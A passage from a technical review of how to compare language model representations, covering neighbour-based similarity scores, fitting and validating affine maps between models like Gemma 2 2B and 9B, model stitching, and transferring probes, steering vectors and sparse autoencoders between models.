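A separate challenge comes from *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which extends the test from 1,024 images and captions towards a million and finds that the trend between mKNN and language performance weakens. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that at least part of the fall in the scores comes from keeping k fixed. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the larger test depends on much finer distinctions. Two models could agree that a photograph of a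 spaniel belongs with other dogs but disagree about which ten of several thousand dogs are closest. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes more generally that a similarity score depends on the inputs as well as the models, so no single score describes how similar two models are.

### Shared neighbours and shared distances

CKA and mKNN differ in two ways. CKA compares all the inputs, while mKNN compares only near ones. CKA also depends on the numerical similarities between inputs, while mKNN depends only on which inputs are neighbours. Either difference could explain the loss of the global trend. Gröger and colleagues tried to separate them with a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs. Most pairs of models showed no significant similarity on this measure, and they concluded that models agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. But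 this test may have been too insensitive, because its raw scores were near 1 for all models, as expected if almost every input counted as similar only to itself.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful comparison, supplementing mKNN with a global measure that ignores distances. The measure uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. Across the same 204 pairs, with the same calibration, this score generally rose with model size, much as mKNN did. All pairs scored significantly above chance, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

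They conclude that models also converge globally if one compares links instead of distances. But much of the spanning tree is local. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so some of the correlation with mKNN is built in. The remaining links include some between clusters, but they don't directly measure how two distant inputs are arranged relative to each other. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

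To test distances, they kept the shared links and gave each a weight that depends on how well the models agree about its length:

weight = exp( −|log D_X − log D_Y| / t )

D_X and D_Y are the lengths of the link in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model, and t sets the tolerance for differences between them. If these lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for t = 1, 0.39 for t = 0.1 and almost zero for t = 0.01.

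| Tolerance t | mKNN score that remains | Spanning-tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because a stricter tolerance can only lower the weights. The scores in the first two rows are roughly what we would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10% to 20%. That level of agreement could be unremarkable, because distances in high-dimensional spaces often vary little from one pair of inputs to the next.

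The trend with model size also flattened as the tolerance became stricter, for both near neighbours and spanning trees. You et al. found the same pattern when they measured distances differently and when they compared video models with language models. More capable models therefore agree more on which inputs belong together, but there is much less evidence that they agree more on the distances between them.

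### What neighbour agreement means for linear maps

Two models can have identical nearest neighbours even when no affine map between them fits well. Suppose two models process 1,000 texts from successive dates. The first places the texts at equal steps along a straight line, and the second places them at equal steps around a circle, with a gap just wide enough that the earliest and latest texts aren't neighbours. Every text has the same ten nearest neighbours in both models, so mKNN is 1. The best affine map from the line to the circle explains only about 30% of the variance, and the best one from the circle to the line explains only about 60%.

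Within a few weeks of any date, the circle is nearly straight, so an affine map would work well. But each period needs its own map, as neighbourhoods of words did in the translation of word vectors. A steering vector that means "later" in the first model would therefore correspond to a different direction in the second model for each period.

mKNN can also be low when an exact affine map exists from one model to the other. If one model stores French three times as strongly as another, an exact affine map connects them, but a text's nearest neighbours may differ between them. A large model may also have a few high-variance features that the small one lacks. These change which texts are closest in the large model, but an affine map from large to small can still be exact. Low mKNN is therefore not evidence against a linear map, at least in that direction.

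For this reason, *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) measures the two properties separately, using models of images from two astronomical surveys that observed the same objects with different instruments. It computes neighbour agreement on the original states, then fits an affine map on some of the objects and recomputes the agreement on others. If scaling up raised only the second score, larger models would be easier to map onto each other, but their original geometries would be no more alike.

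The Platonic debate provides only indirect evidence about language models of different sizes. Its main trends come from comparing a language model with an image or video model, which receive different information about the same thing. Two language models from one family process the same text, divided into the same tokens, so their representations could be far more similar. One can test directly whether an affine map connects their hidden states by fitting the map on some texts and measuring its errors on others.

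## How to fit and check a linear map between two models

The LRT hypothesis predicts that a matrix A and an offset p convert the states of a source model into those of a target model. To test this, a researcher chooses two models, a layer in each and a collection of texts, and runs both models on the texts. The researcher then fits A and p on some of the resulting states and measures the error on the rest. Each choice in this procedure can change the measured error even if the models' features stay the same.

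### Choosing the models

Models in one family usually share a tokenizer, training data and most of their architecture, so a good map within a family doesn't show which of these matters. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, by a self-described newcomer to interpretability, compared small models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. Similarity was four to nine times as high within families as across architectures, and linear maps also worked better within families. This is weak evidence, and it can't separate the three explanations because the families differ in all three.

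Bello and colleagues used Gemma 2 models, and the 2B and 9B versions also share a training method. Most language models learn from the actual next token in each training text, but these two learned by distillation from a larger teacher. If the teacher gives "roi" 60% and "prince" 25%, the student is trained to match both numbers, whichever word the text contains. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) states that only the 27B model was trained from scratch. It also mentions distillation "from 27B to 9B", and *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) names the 27B model as the teacher of both smaller ones.

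Distillation from a teacher can change a small model considerably. In one of the Gemma Team's tests, a 2B model distilled from a 7B teacher averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for a 2B model trained from scratch on the same amount of text. A shared teacher might also make two students' states more alike, because both are trained to match the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues proved that identical predictions force a linear relation between final states of equal width. Nobody knows how large this effect is in the middle layers of the Gemma models. It may be small, since the image models that Nielsen and colleagues distilled in this way lost some of the concepts that could be read linearly from their teacher. Still, even if a linear map works well between the two Gemma models, one might not work as well between models without a common teacher.

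The Gemma models also don't quite meet the condition of equal training data. The 2B model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on 8 trillion, from the same kinds of sources.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The Pythia pair is the cleanest test because its developers trained every size on the same public text without a teacher model, but the larger model has only about twice as many parameters as the smaller one. Pythia also includes much larger models, so researchers could test how the map changes as the size gap grows while keeping the data fixed.

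A map between two models of the same size, trained with different seeds, would be a useful baseline. Suppose a map from one 160M model to another explains 85% of the variance, and a map from a 70M model to the same target explains 80%. Most of the variance that the second map leaves unexplained would then have nothing to do with size.

### Choosing layers and text

In the earliest layers, a state mostly reflects the current token, so two models with the same tokenizer may be easy to map onto each other even if they later compute different things. In the last layers, the state mostly reflects the prediction. The middle layers are therefore a better test of whether the models share more abstract features, but it is less clear which middle layers of the two models correspond.

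Bello and colleagues say they chose layers at a similar relative depth, but their listed settings pair layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 20 of the 9B model for all three maps. The models have 26 and 42 layers, so these layers are 77% and 48% of the way through. Chen and colleagues also started from layer 20 of the 2B model, but they searched the 9B model for the layer with the highest average SVCCA correlation and chose layer 33, which is 79% of the way through. If layer 33 is the better match, Bello and colleagues made their map harder to fit than necessary, and a poor fit would have been weak evidence against their hypothesis.

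Searching for the best layer also biases the score upward, as it does with similarity measures. The researcher should therefore choose the layer on one set of texts and report the score on another. If there is a chance baseline, it should come from the same search.

The text used to fit the map determines which features it can learn. Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text. For models trained to follow instructions, they made chat conversations a third of the data. In ten million tokens, a feature active on one token in 100,000 appears about 100 times. A feature that appears only in Korean text may not appear at all if the sample is English, and a good score on English web pages is weak evidence that the map handles that feature.

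Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on 180,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and tested them on the next 1,000 samples. To save computation, they limited the samples for the Gemma models to 128 tokens. A feature that depends on something several pages earlier can't appear in such short samples.

They also left out all special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. This can matter a great deal because the state at the first position may be far longer than the others. Suppose a text has 512 tokens and the first state is 50 times as long as each of the others. Its squared length is then 2,500 times that of any other state and about 83% of the total for the text, so a map could explain about 83% of the variance just by getting that position right. However, a map fitted without special tokens may fail on them, which is a problem for chat models because they use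 these tokens to separate the user's messages from the model's.

### Pairing the tokens

If both models have the same tokenizer, researchers can pair the state at position 12 in one model with the state at position 12 in the other. Different tokenizers may put different text at position 12, so researchers can instead pair tokens by character offsets, the positions in the original text where each token starts and ends.

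Suppose one tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un" and "believable", and the other into "unbeliev" and "able". Only the last pieces end at the same character. The researcher can pair the states at those pieces because most language models process text from left to right, so both states depend on the same text. The researcher drops the states at "un" and "unbeliev" because they have no match.

This method samples too many ends of words, where tokenizers usually agree, and too few word fragments. The two models may also have different next tokens to predict at a matched position. After "the", one might have to predict the whole word "unbelievable" and the other only the piece "unbeliev". Part of each state encodes the next token, so a map may fit less well even if both models represent the text so far in the same way. Bello and colleagues consider tokenization a major obstacle to extending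 their method beyond one family.

### Fitting the map

The standard method is least squares with a penalty on large weights, known as ridge regression. It chooses A and p to minimise

Σ ‖A h_S(x) + p − h_T(x)‖² + λ‖A‖²

where the sum runs over the paired tokens, ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

A = C_TS (C_SS + λI)⁻¹  and  p = m_T − A m_S.

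Here m_S and m_T are the average states of the two models. C_SS is the sum over all tokens of (h_S − m_S)(h_S − m_S)ᵀ, C_TS is the sum of (h_T − m_T)(h_S − m_S)ᵀ, and I is the identity matrix.

For the map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, A has 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns, or about 8.3 million weights. Given 2,304 tokens or fewer, least squares can usually find a map that fits perfectly, even if the two models have nothing in common. Yao and colleagues point out a similar problem with measures that allow any invertible linear map, which can't distinguish representations when the width is at least the number of inputs.

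More tokens reduce the problem gradually. The table shows the expected explained variance when both sets of states are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the source has width 2,304 and λ is zero.

| Tokens used for fitting | Explained variance on the same tokens | Explained variance on new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 77% | −330% |
| 10,000 | 23% | −30% |
| 100,000 | 2% | −2% |

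A negative score means that the map predicts the new states worse than their average would. This is why the score must come from unseen text. That text should consist of whole documents, because tokens from the same document share a topic and style, and a random split would put tokens from one document in both the training and test sets. For the same reason, 100,000 tokens from a few documents provide much less information than 100,000 independent ones.

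The penalty prevents the worst of these failures, but it shrinks some features more than others. It multiplies the map's weights along each principal direction of the source states by s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of squared deviations along that direction. With λ = 1,000, a direction with s = 1,000,000 keeps 99.9% of its weight and one with s = 1,000 keeps half. A rare feature tends to have a small s, so the map may shrink it even if both models represent it perfectly. Researchers usually choose the λ that gives the best predictions on a separate set of texts, which may not be the best λ for rare features.

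Both Bello and colleagues and Chen and colleagues fitted their maps by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks. Gradient descent avoids inverting a matrix and allows objectives other than squared error. Bello and colleagues, for example, write their objective with the length of the error instead of its square, which gives unusually long states less influence.

Chen and colleagues trained two maps together, one from the small model to the large one and one back. Their objective adds the squared errors of both maps and the squared errors of the two round trips, one starting from each model. Without the round-trip terms, two least-squares maps generally don't undo each other. Suppose each model has a single number with variance 1 and the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8. The best prediction in either direction is 0.8 times the input, so a round trip returns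 only 0.64 of the original value.

### What each check measures

The basic score is explained variance on unseen text:

1 − Σ ‖A h_S(x) + p − h_T(x)‖² / Σ ‖h_T(x) − m_T‖²

The denominator is the error from always predicting the average state. Without it, an error has no clear meaning. Bello and colleagues report a final validation loss of 5.935 for their map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B. If this is the typical length of the error, about 35% of the variance is unexplained when the target states are typically 10 units from their average, but only about 0.35% when they are typically 100 units away. If 5.935 is instead the mean squared error per entry, the typical length of the error across all 3,584 entries is √(5.935 × 3,584), or about 146. The scale of the target states can't be guessed, because the length of a state can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and between places within a layer,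 as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models.

Two losses are comparable if they measure error on the same target states. Bello and colleagues also predicted the same layer of the 9B model from the coefficients of a sparse autoencoder on the 2B model, and the loss was 5.437, about 8% lower than with the affine map. The coefficients are a nonlinear function of the 2B model's state, so that state contains some information about the 9B state that the affine map didn't use. This is evidence that the relation isn't exactly affine, but it isn't specific evidence for shared features, since another large set of nonlinear functions might have lowered the loss as much.

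Explained variance can be negative for related models too. *Features of SAEs are universal* compared nine Pythia 70M models trained from different seeds. An autoencoder trained on one model had a negative reconstruction score when applied directly to another model's states, although the models had the same width. The post attributes this to an unknown rotation between the models, which a fitted map is meant to find.

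A high score on unseen text can have several explanations. If a researcher shuffles the pairing of tokens and refits the map, the score should fall to about zero, but that drop shows only that the two models' states are related somehow. A stricter baseline predicts each target state as the average target state for the current token. If the fitted map scores higher than this baseline, the difference can't come just from recognising the token.

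Explained variance also hides errors in features that contribute little of it, as in the case of the small model that lacked politeness. To find these, one can compute the error for each feature separately. If w is a probe for French in the large model, the score for French is

1 − variance of w·(A h_S + p − h_T) / variance of w·h_T

In that example, the score is 1 for French and 0 for politeness. The per-feature score requires a list of features, so it can't reveal missing features that nobody thought to test. Mistakes in the probes also affect the score. If the French probe partly detects men, a map that conveys only gender can get a positive score for French.

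A round trip from a small model to a large one and back can be perfect even if the models share nothing. For example, the upward map could copy the small model's state into the first 2,304 entries of a 3,584-entry vector and fill the rest with zeros, and the downward map could delete the zeros. A perfect round trip therefore shows only that the upward map loses no information about the small model's state, not that its output resembles a state of the large model. The round trip from large to small and back is more demanding because everything has to fit through the smaller width. If each one-way map also scores well, this round trip shows how much of the large model's state can be preserved in the small model's space.

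To test whether the map's errors affect the target model's predictions, the researcher replaces the target model's state with the mapped one, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much the next-token loss increases. Lieberum and colleagues applied this check to their autoencoders and found that errors in the residual stream increased the loss more than errors in the outputs of individual components, even though the share of unexplained variance was roughly the same. They suspect this is because all later layers read from the residual stream, while a single component contributes only a small part of it.

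The two measures can also disagree about which map is better. Chen and colleagues moved an autoencoder from the small model in each pair to the large one. The transferred autoencoder left 39% of the variance unexplained in GPT-2 medium and 42% in Gemma 2 9B, but it raised the loss by 0.96 in GPT-2 medium and only 0.85 in Gemma. These errors come partly from the autoencoders themselves, and a given increase in loss may not mean the same thing in both models.

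A small increase in loss can also hide a missing feature. If a feature matters for one token in 10,000 and its absence raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. The feature might still be the one a researcher cares about, such as a sign that the model is about to refuse a harmful request.

Researchers can test such features directly with a behavioural test, in which they move a steering vector to the target model and check whether its behaviour changes as intended. This can succeed even when the map is poor overall, because only one direction has to be right, so it is important to test behaviours that were not used to fit the map. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) reports that a linear map between language models carried over to steering vectors for other concepts.

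Random directions are a useful control for tests of this kind. For example, *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* used ridge regression to fit a map from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-3-27B, a model from a different family. It then mapped 45 directions from a Qwen feature dictionary into Gemma and gave them to a tool that describes Gemma's activations in words. These descriptions were much closer to those from the corresponding Qwen tool than descriptions of random directions were. This suggests that the map preserves some meaning across families, but a description can be about the right topic even if the direction is only roughly right.

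### How to move vectors and probes

Once a researcher has a map, the correct way to use it depends on what is being moved. Suppose h′ = Ah + t relates two models of equal width and A is invertible. A steering vector is the difference between two states, so the offset cancels:

(Ah₁ + t) − (Ah₂ + t) = A(h₁ − h₂)

The rule for steering vectors is therefore the same as without an offset: v becomes Av. For a probe that computes w·h + b, the weights also change as before, but the constant has to compensate for the offset:

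w′ = A^{-⊤}w  and  b′ = b − w′·t.

Suppose the first entry of the source state represents French and the second represents politeness. Let A have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and let t be (0, 5). The source state (3, 1) then becomes (7, 6). The steering vector for French and the probe for French are both (1, 0) in the source. In the target, the steering vector is (2, 0), while the probe has the weights (0.5, −0.5) and the constant 2.5, so the two vectors are 45 degrees apart. For the state (7, 6), the probe gives 3.5 − 3 + 2.5 = 3, which matches the French entry in the source state. If the researcher had mapped the probe like a steering vector, its weights would have been (2, 0), and it would have responded to politeness as well as French.

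When the models differ in width, A has no inverse, so Chen and colleagues use their two maps for different purposes. To move a steering vector from the small model to the large one, they multiply it by the matrix of the upward map. To use a small model's probe w on the large model, they map the large model's states down and apply w there. If D is the matrix of the downward map, this is the same as using the probe Dᵀw in the large model. If D exactly undid A, Dᵀw would give the same output on a mapped state as w gives on the original small-model state.

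The same rules apply to a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder directions transform like probes because they read features from a state, while its decoder directions transform like steering vectors because they add features to a state.

| Object | In the source | In the target |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | h | Ah + t |
| Steering vector or decoder direction | v | Av |
| Probe or encoder direction | w | A^{-⊤}w |
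| Probe constant | b | b − (A^{-⊤}w)·t |
| Decoder offset | c | Ac + t |

Bello and colleagues give a different rule for steering vectors, Av + p, where p is the offset of their fitted map. This rule treats a steering vector, which is a difference between states, as if it were a state. In the example, the vector (1, 0) makes the text more French and (−1, 0) makes it less French. The rule turns them into (2, 5) and (−2, 5), which are only about 44 degrees apart and both mostly increase politeness. The direction of the moved vector also depends on the length of v, because the offset matters less when v is long.

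The effect on their experiments depends on how long p is relative to Av, which they don't report. If p is short, the two rules give nearly the same direction, but if it is long, all their moved vectors share a large component unrelated to the behaviour in question. Steering with p alone would be a simple check. Chen and colleagues leave out the offset.

A steering vector's strength may not carry over between models, because the map A can stretch some directions more than others. A moderate push in the small model may be far too strong or too weak in the large one. Chen and colleagues therefore rescale each mapped vector to length 1 and use the large model's states to set the strength.

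### Which scores depend on the coordinates

Yao and colleagues place these rules in a more general argument that any claim about representations treats some changes to the states as only changes of description. They propose that researchers specify these changes as a group, which is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. The affine group contains all invertible affine maps. The similarity group contains only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, and the isometry group also excludes scaling. A larger group makes a claim stronger, because the claim must hold under more transformations.

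A procedure respects the group if transforming the states and then applying the procedure gives the same result as applying the procedure and then transforming its result. Taking the difference between two average states respects the whole affine group, but finding the direction of greatest variance does not. Suppose French has variance 4 and politeness has variance 1, so the direction of greatest variance is French. If the map triples politeness and leaves French unchanged, the variance of politeness becomes 9 and the direction of greatest variance is now politeness. Mapping this direction from one model to another may therefore give a different vector than computing it directly in the second model, even if the map is perfect.

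The LRT hypothesis allows any affine map, but explained variance depends on the scale of each direction in the target. Suppose French has variance 9 in the target, politeness has variance 1, and the source contains only French. The map explains 90% of the variance. If we stretch the politeness axis threefold and refit the map, it explains only 50%, although it recovers the same feature. Canonical correlations are the same in both cases. The ridge penalty also makes the fit depend on the scale of the source, because stretching a source axis changes how much the penalty shrinks that axis's coefficients.

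Explained variance can still be useful because the original scale may matter to the model's computation. The Gemma models normalise the length of their states at every layer, so stretching one axis would change what they compute unless their later layers were also changed in a more complicated way. But a statement such as "the map captures 90% of the large model's representation" depends on that scale, which is not part of the hypothesis. Per-feature scores avoid part of the problem because stretching an axis changes the numerator and the denominator equally.

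### A fit that needed a control

A control can greatly change how a result should be interpreted. Bello and colleagues regressed one Gemma feature dictionary on the other and got an error of about 114, which is chance level if the directions in the dictionaries have length 1. They do, because Lieberum and colleagues, who trained the dictionaries, reset every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step, and their rescaling before release changed only the offsets and thresholds.

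On average, 3,584 unrelated columns would explain 3,584/16,384, or 21.9%, of the 2B dictionary's variance, measured as squared length. The actual fit explained slightly less, 1 − 114²/128², or about 20.7%. These percentages are calculated here and are not published results. The average error per entry was about 0.019, nearly as large as the typical entry, which is 1/√2,304, or about 0.021.

Bello and colleagues don't state how they scaled the random matrices they used for comparison. If the entries came from a standard normal distribution, a common default, each row of the random target would have a length of about 48 instead of 1, and the expected error would be about 113 × 48, or roughly 5,400. With rows of length 1, the random matrices would have given an error of about 113, almost the same as that of the real dictionaries.

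Two simple checks would have revealed the problem. The first is to shuffle the rows of the 9B dictionary and repeat the fit. Shuffling keeps every direction and its length but destroys any correspondence between the dictionaries. The second is to fit on half of the rows and test on the other half, where unrelated dictionaries would have an explained variance of about −78%.

Even with these checks, the fit couldn't have detected shared features, because they have different numbers in the two dictionaries. The derivation by Bello and colleagues allows for this, but the regression does not. One would first have to match the rows, for example by comparing the texts on which each feature is active.

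## Running one model's states through another model

In stitching, a researcher runs the first layers of the source model, maps the resulting state into the target model's space, and runs the target's remaining layers on the mapped state. If the combined model performs nearly as well as the target alone, the target can use the source's states.

### What a working stitch shows

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching for image networks in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence* (2015). Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak returned to it in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021). They froze both networks and trained only a simple layer between them, so that the new layer could add little computation of its own. Independently trained networks were compatible, which fits the hypothesis that all successful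 networks learn roughly the same internal representations. *Model Stitching* extended the method to layers of different shapes and found that late layers of one small network could feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. This suggests that stitching can also work between layers that represent different things.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases in which stitching succeeds even though the networks represent entirely different things. They trained one network to recognise grey handwritten digits and another to recognise the colours of plain patches. They then assigned a digit to each colour, stitched the colour network into the digit network, and trained the stitch on the patches. The combined network was right 100% of the time, although none of the patches contained a digit. The digit network was right 99% of the time on its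 own task.

The source of the states doesn't have to be a network. Smith and colleagues replaced the states with clusters of random noise, one cluster per class, and a network trained on ImageNet photographs classified the noise with at least 96.6% accuracy at all but the two earliest stitching points. The same network's accuracy on real photographs was 76.1%. They also stitched a network for ImageNet photographs into one for birdsong. The combined network classified ten kinds of photograph with 88.4% accuracy, higher than the birdsong network's 78.0% on ten kinds of bird.

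Linear algebra explains these successes. If a source model puts ten classes into ten tight clusters with linearly independent centres, a linear map can send those centres to any ten points, including the places where the target model represents its own ten classes. Smith and colleagues even stitched a digit network to itself so that it labelled every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on.

Most of these stitches were trained on labels, so the map could use any method that produced the right answer. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, distinguish this from training the map to reproduce the target's outputs, and from direct matching, in which the map has to reproduce the target's state for the same input. Direct matching should fail in the patch example, because the map would be trained to produce the digit network's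 state for a plain patch, and that state can't be used to identify a digit.

Direct matching can still mislead if features are correlated in the data, as in the earlier example of politeness and French. If every 7 in the sample has a blue background, a colour network's state predicts the digit network's average state for a 7.

To address this problem, Athanasiadis and colleagues fit the stitch on artificial images and test it on real ones. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the source network gives it almost the same state as the real image. If the source network relies on colour, the result might be a blue smear in place of a blue 7. A target network that relies on shape responds differently to the smear and to the 7, so a stitch fitted on smears works badly on digits. With this change, stitching gave more plausible results for networks that rely on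 different cues. It also showed that ordinary image networks have less in common with networks hardened against adversarial images than earlier studies had suggested.

Their experiments used image classifiers. The method would be harder to apply to language models, because words can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can. A rough equivalent would be to collect pairs of sentences that the small model represents almost identically, such as a polite and a rude version of the same request, and check whether the large model represents them differently.

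### Small and large models from one family

Chen and colleagues stitched language models of different sizes using direct matching on ordinary web text. They fitted the paired maps described earlier, with a penalty on round-trip errors. They chose direct matching because training on next-token predictions would have required computing gradients through the later layers of both models. With this method, the examples with patches and noise don't apply to their results.

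The table shows the next-token loss on held-out web text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small to large and back | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
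| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

All six one-way hybrids predict the next token worse than either of their component models. The hybrid that feeds Gemma 2 2B's states into the 9B model has a loss of 3.28. On geometric average, it assigns the actual next token 40% of the probability that the 9B model assigns it, and 47% of the probability that the 2B model assigns it.

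Chen and colleagues describe the hybrids' performance as close to that of the original models and say that the weaker model limits it. That fits GPT-2, where the small-to-large hybrid is almost exactly as good as GPT-2 small. But the Pythia and Gemma hybrids do worse than the small models, so the weaker model can't be the only limit. The maps do carry over a lot of information, since a model that gave all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8. But that is a very weak baseline, and a better one would be a map that sees only the current token, which Chen and colleagues don't report.

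The losses also need to be compared with what a perfect map would achieve. A perfect map from large to small would reproduce the small model's own state, so the lowest possible loss for Gemma in that direction is 2.52, however much better the 9B model predicts text. Compared with the normal loss of the model that finishes the computation, mapping down adds 0.21 in Gemma and mapping up adds 0.92. The gap is smaller in Pythia (0.61 down, 0.85 up) and barely visible in GPT-2 (0.28 down, 0.31 up). This agrees with the theoretical argument that a map can easily discard information but can't create it.

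The round trips help to explain why mapping up is so costly. When a 9B state goes down to the 2B model's 2,304 dimensions and back up again, the loss rises by only 0.30. So 2,304 numbers are enough to hold most of what the 9B model needs at this layer, and the narrower width explains at most about a third of the 0.92. The rest must come from what the 2B model has computed by layer 20. Either its states lack some of the information, or they hold it in a form that an affine map can't convert. For Pythia and GPT-2, width explains even less. (The round trip from small to large and back is nearly lossless in all three pairs, but that is easy to achieve even for unrelated models.)

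An affine map could achieve lower losses than these. Squared error penalises mistakes in every direction of the target's space, including directions the later layers don't use, which is why Athanasiadis and colleagues consider direct matching too strict in some cases. A map trained on next-token loss would probably make a better hybrid, but its success would be weaker evidence that the two models represent the same things.

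### Transferred dictionaries, probes and steering vectors

Chen and colleagues used the two maps to turn a small model's sparse autoencoder into one for the large model. In effect, the new autoencoder maps a state down, applies the original and maps the result back up. Without further training, it is much worse than the original was in its own model:

| Models | Variance unexplained, original | Variance unexplained, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
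|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues point out that the transferred directions all lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model's states. This can't fully explain the added loss, because the round trip without an autoencoder has the same restriction. In Gemma, the round trip adds 0.30 to the loss and the original autoencoder adds 0.50, which together roughly account for the 0.85. In GPT-2, the two add up to 0.12, far less than the 0.96. Losses don't have to add up like this, but the gap suggests that GPT-2 medium's states, once mapped down, contain much that GPT-2 small's autoencoder has no directions for. The penalty on round trips may encourage this, since it trains the downward map to preserve information about the large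 model even if the small model never represents it.

The transferred autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for training. In Pythia 160M, a dictionary that started from the transferred one reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one that started from random directions. These savings account for fitting the maps, which takes about 1% of the computation needed to train the larger model's dictionary from scratch. They don't account for training the smaller model's dictionary, which takes about two thirds as much computation as training the larger model's. The method therefore saves computation only for someone who already has the smaller model's dictionary or wants both. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps can take more computation than it saves.

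The advantage also seems to shrink with longer training. Chen and colleagues fitted rough curves of error against computation, and in both Pythia and GPT-2 the error fell more slowly from the transferred start than from the random one, as it would if the transfer gave a head start. The transferred directions also moved less during training than random ones, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the transferred directions began close to their final positions. This is only moderate evidence for shared features, because autoencoders can settle on different dictionaries depending on where they start.

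Probes transferred well in the easier direction. Averaged over eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M's hidden states was about as accurate on Pythia 160M's states, once these had been mapped down, as a probe trained directly on the 160M model. Chen and colleagues also tested probes that use only 1 to 50 features from the transferred dictionary. Without retraining, these did much better than chance on most datasets but poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probes on the same features almost closed the gap, so the features still contained the relevant information, but the old probe weights no longer fit them.

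Chen and colleagues computed a steering vector for each of 20 European languages from the average states on English sentences and their translations. They moved the vectors between the two Gemma models and counted how often the answers to 163 English prompts were in the intended language. Without steering, this almost never happened. The table shows some of the results.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
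|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 63% | 9% | 62% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Six of the 20 vectors from the 2B model worked more than half the time in the 9B model: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. Swedish and Danish worked occasionally, and the other twelve hardly ever did. Across all 20 languages, the transferred vectors worked 22% of the time on average, and the 9B model's own vectors 32%. These averages make the transfer look better than it is, because the 9B model's own vectors for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese are oddly weak, and the transferred ones worked far more often. Without these four languages, the averages are 13% for the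 transferred vectors and 37% for the 9B model's own.

The French result is good evidence that the map found a useful direction, because it succeeded where the standard method in the large model failed. It is unclear why the standard method failed. The 9B model can evidently be steered into French, so its own vector may have pointed in a slightly wrong direction or been applied at the wrong strength.

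Greek shows the opposite problem. Both models have a Greek direction that works more than 80% of the time, but the map doesn't take one to the other. Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that were more common in the web text used to fit the map. That text is mostly English, so it may have contained too little Greek. Refitting the map with more Greek text would show whether the failure comes from the map or the models. Until someone does this, the failures are weak evidence that the models represent these languages differently.

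Steering the chat versions of the models to follow formatting instructions worked less well, especially when steering vectors were transferred from a small model to a larger one. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the data used to fit the map didn't include the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Some of the steering vectors were also computed from only about ten pairs of examples.

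### Which features survive the map

Chen and colleagues sorted the features of a small model's dictionary into structural and semantic ones to see whether one kind transfers better than the other. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times with the same grammar but unrelated content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They counted a feature as structural if it was active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, and as semantic if it was active on only some, such as one for food. The sorting is imperfect, since a feature for the word "But" would also count as structural if every version kept it.

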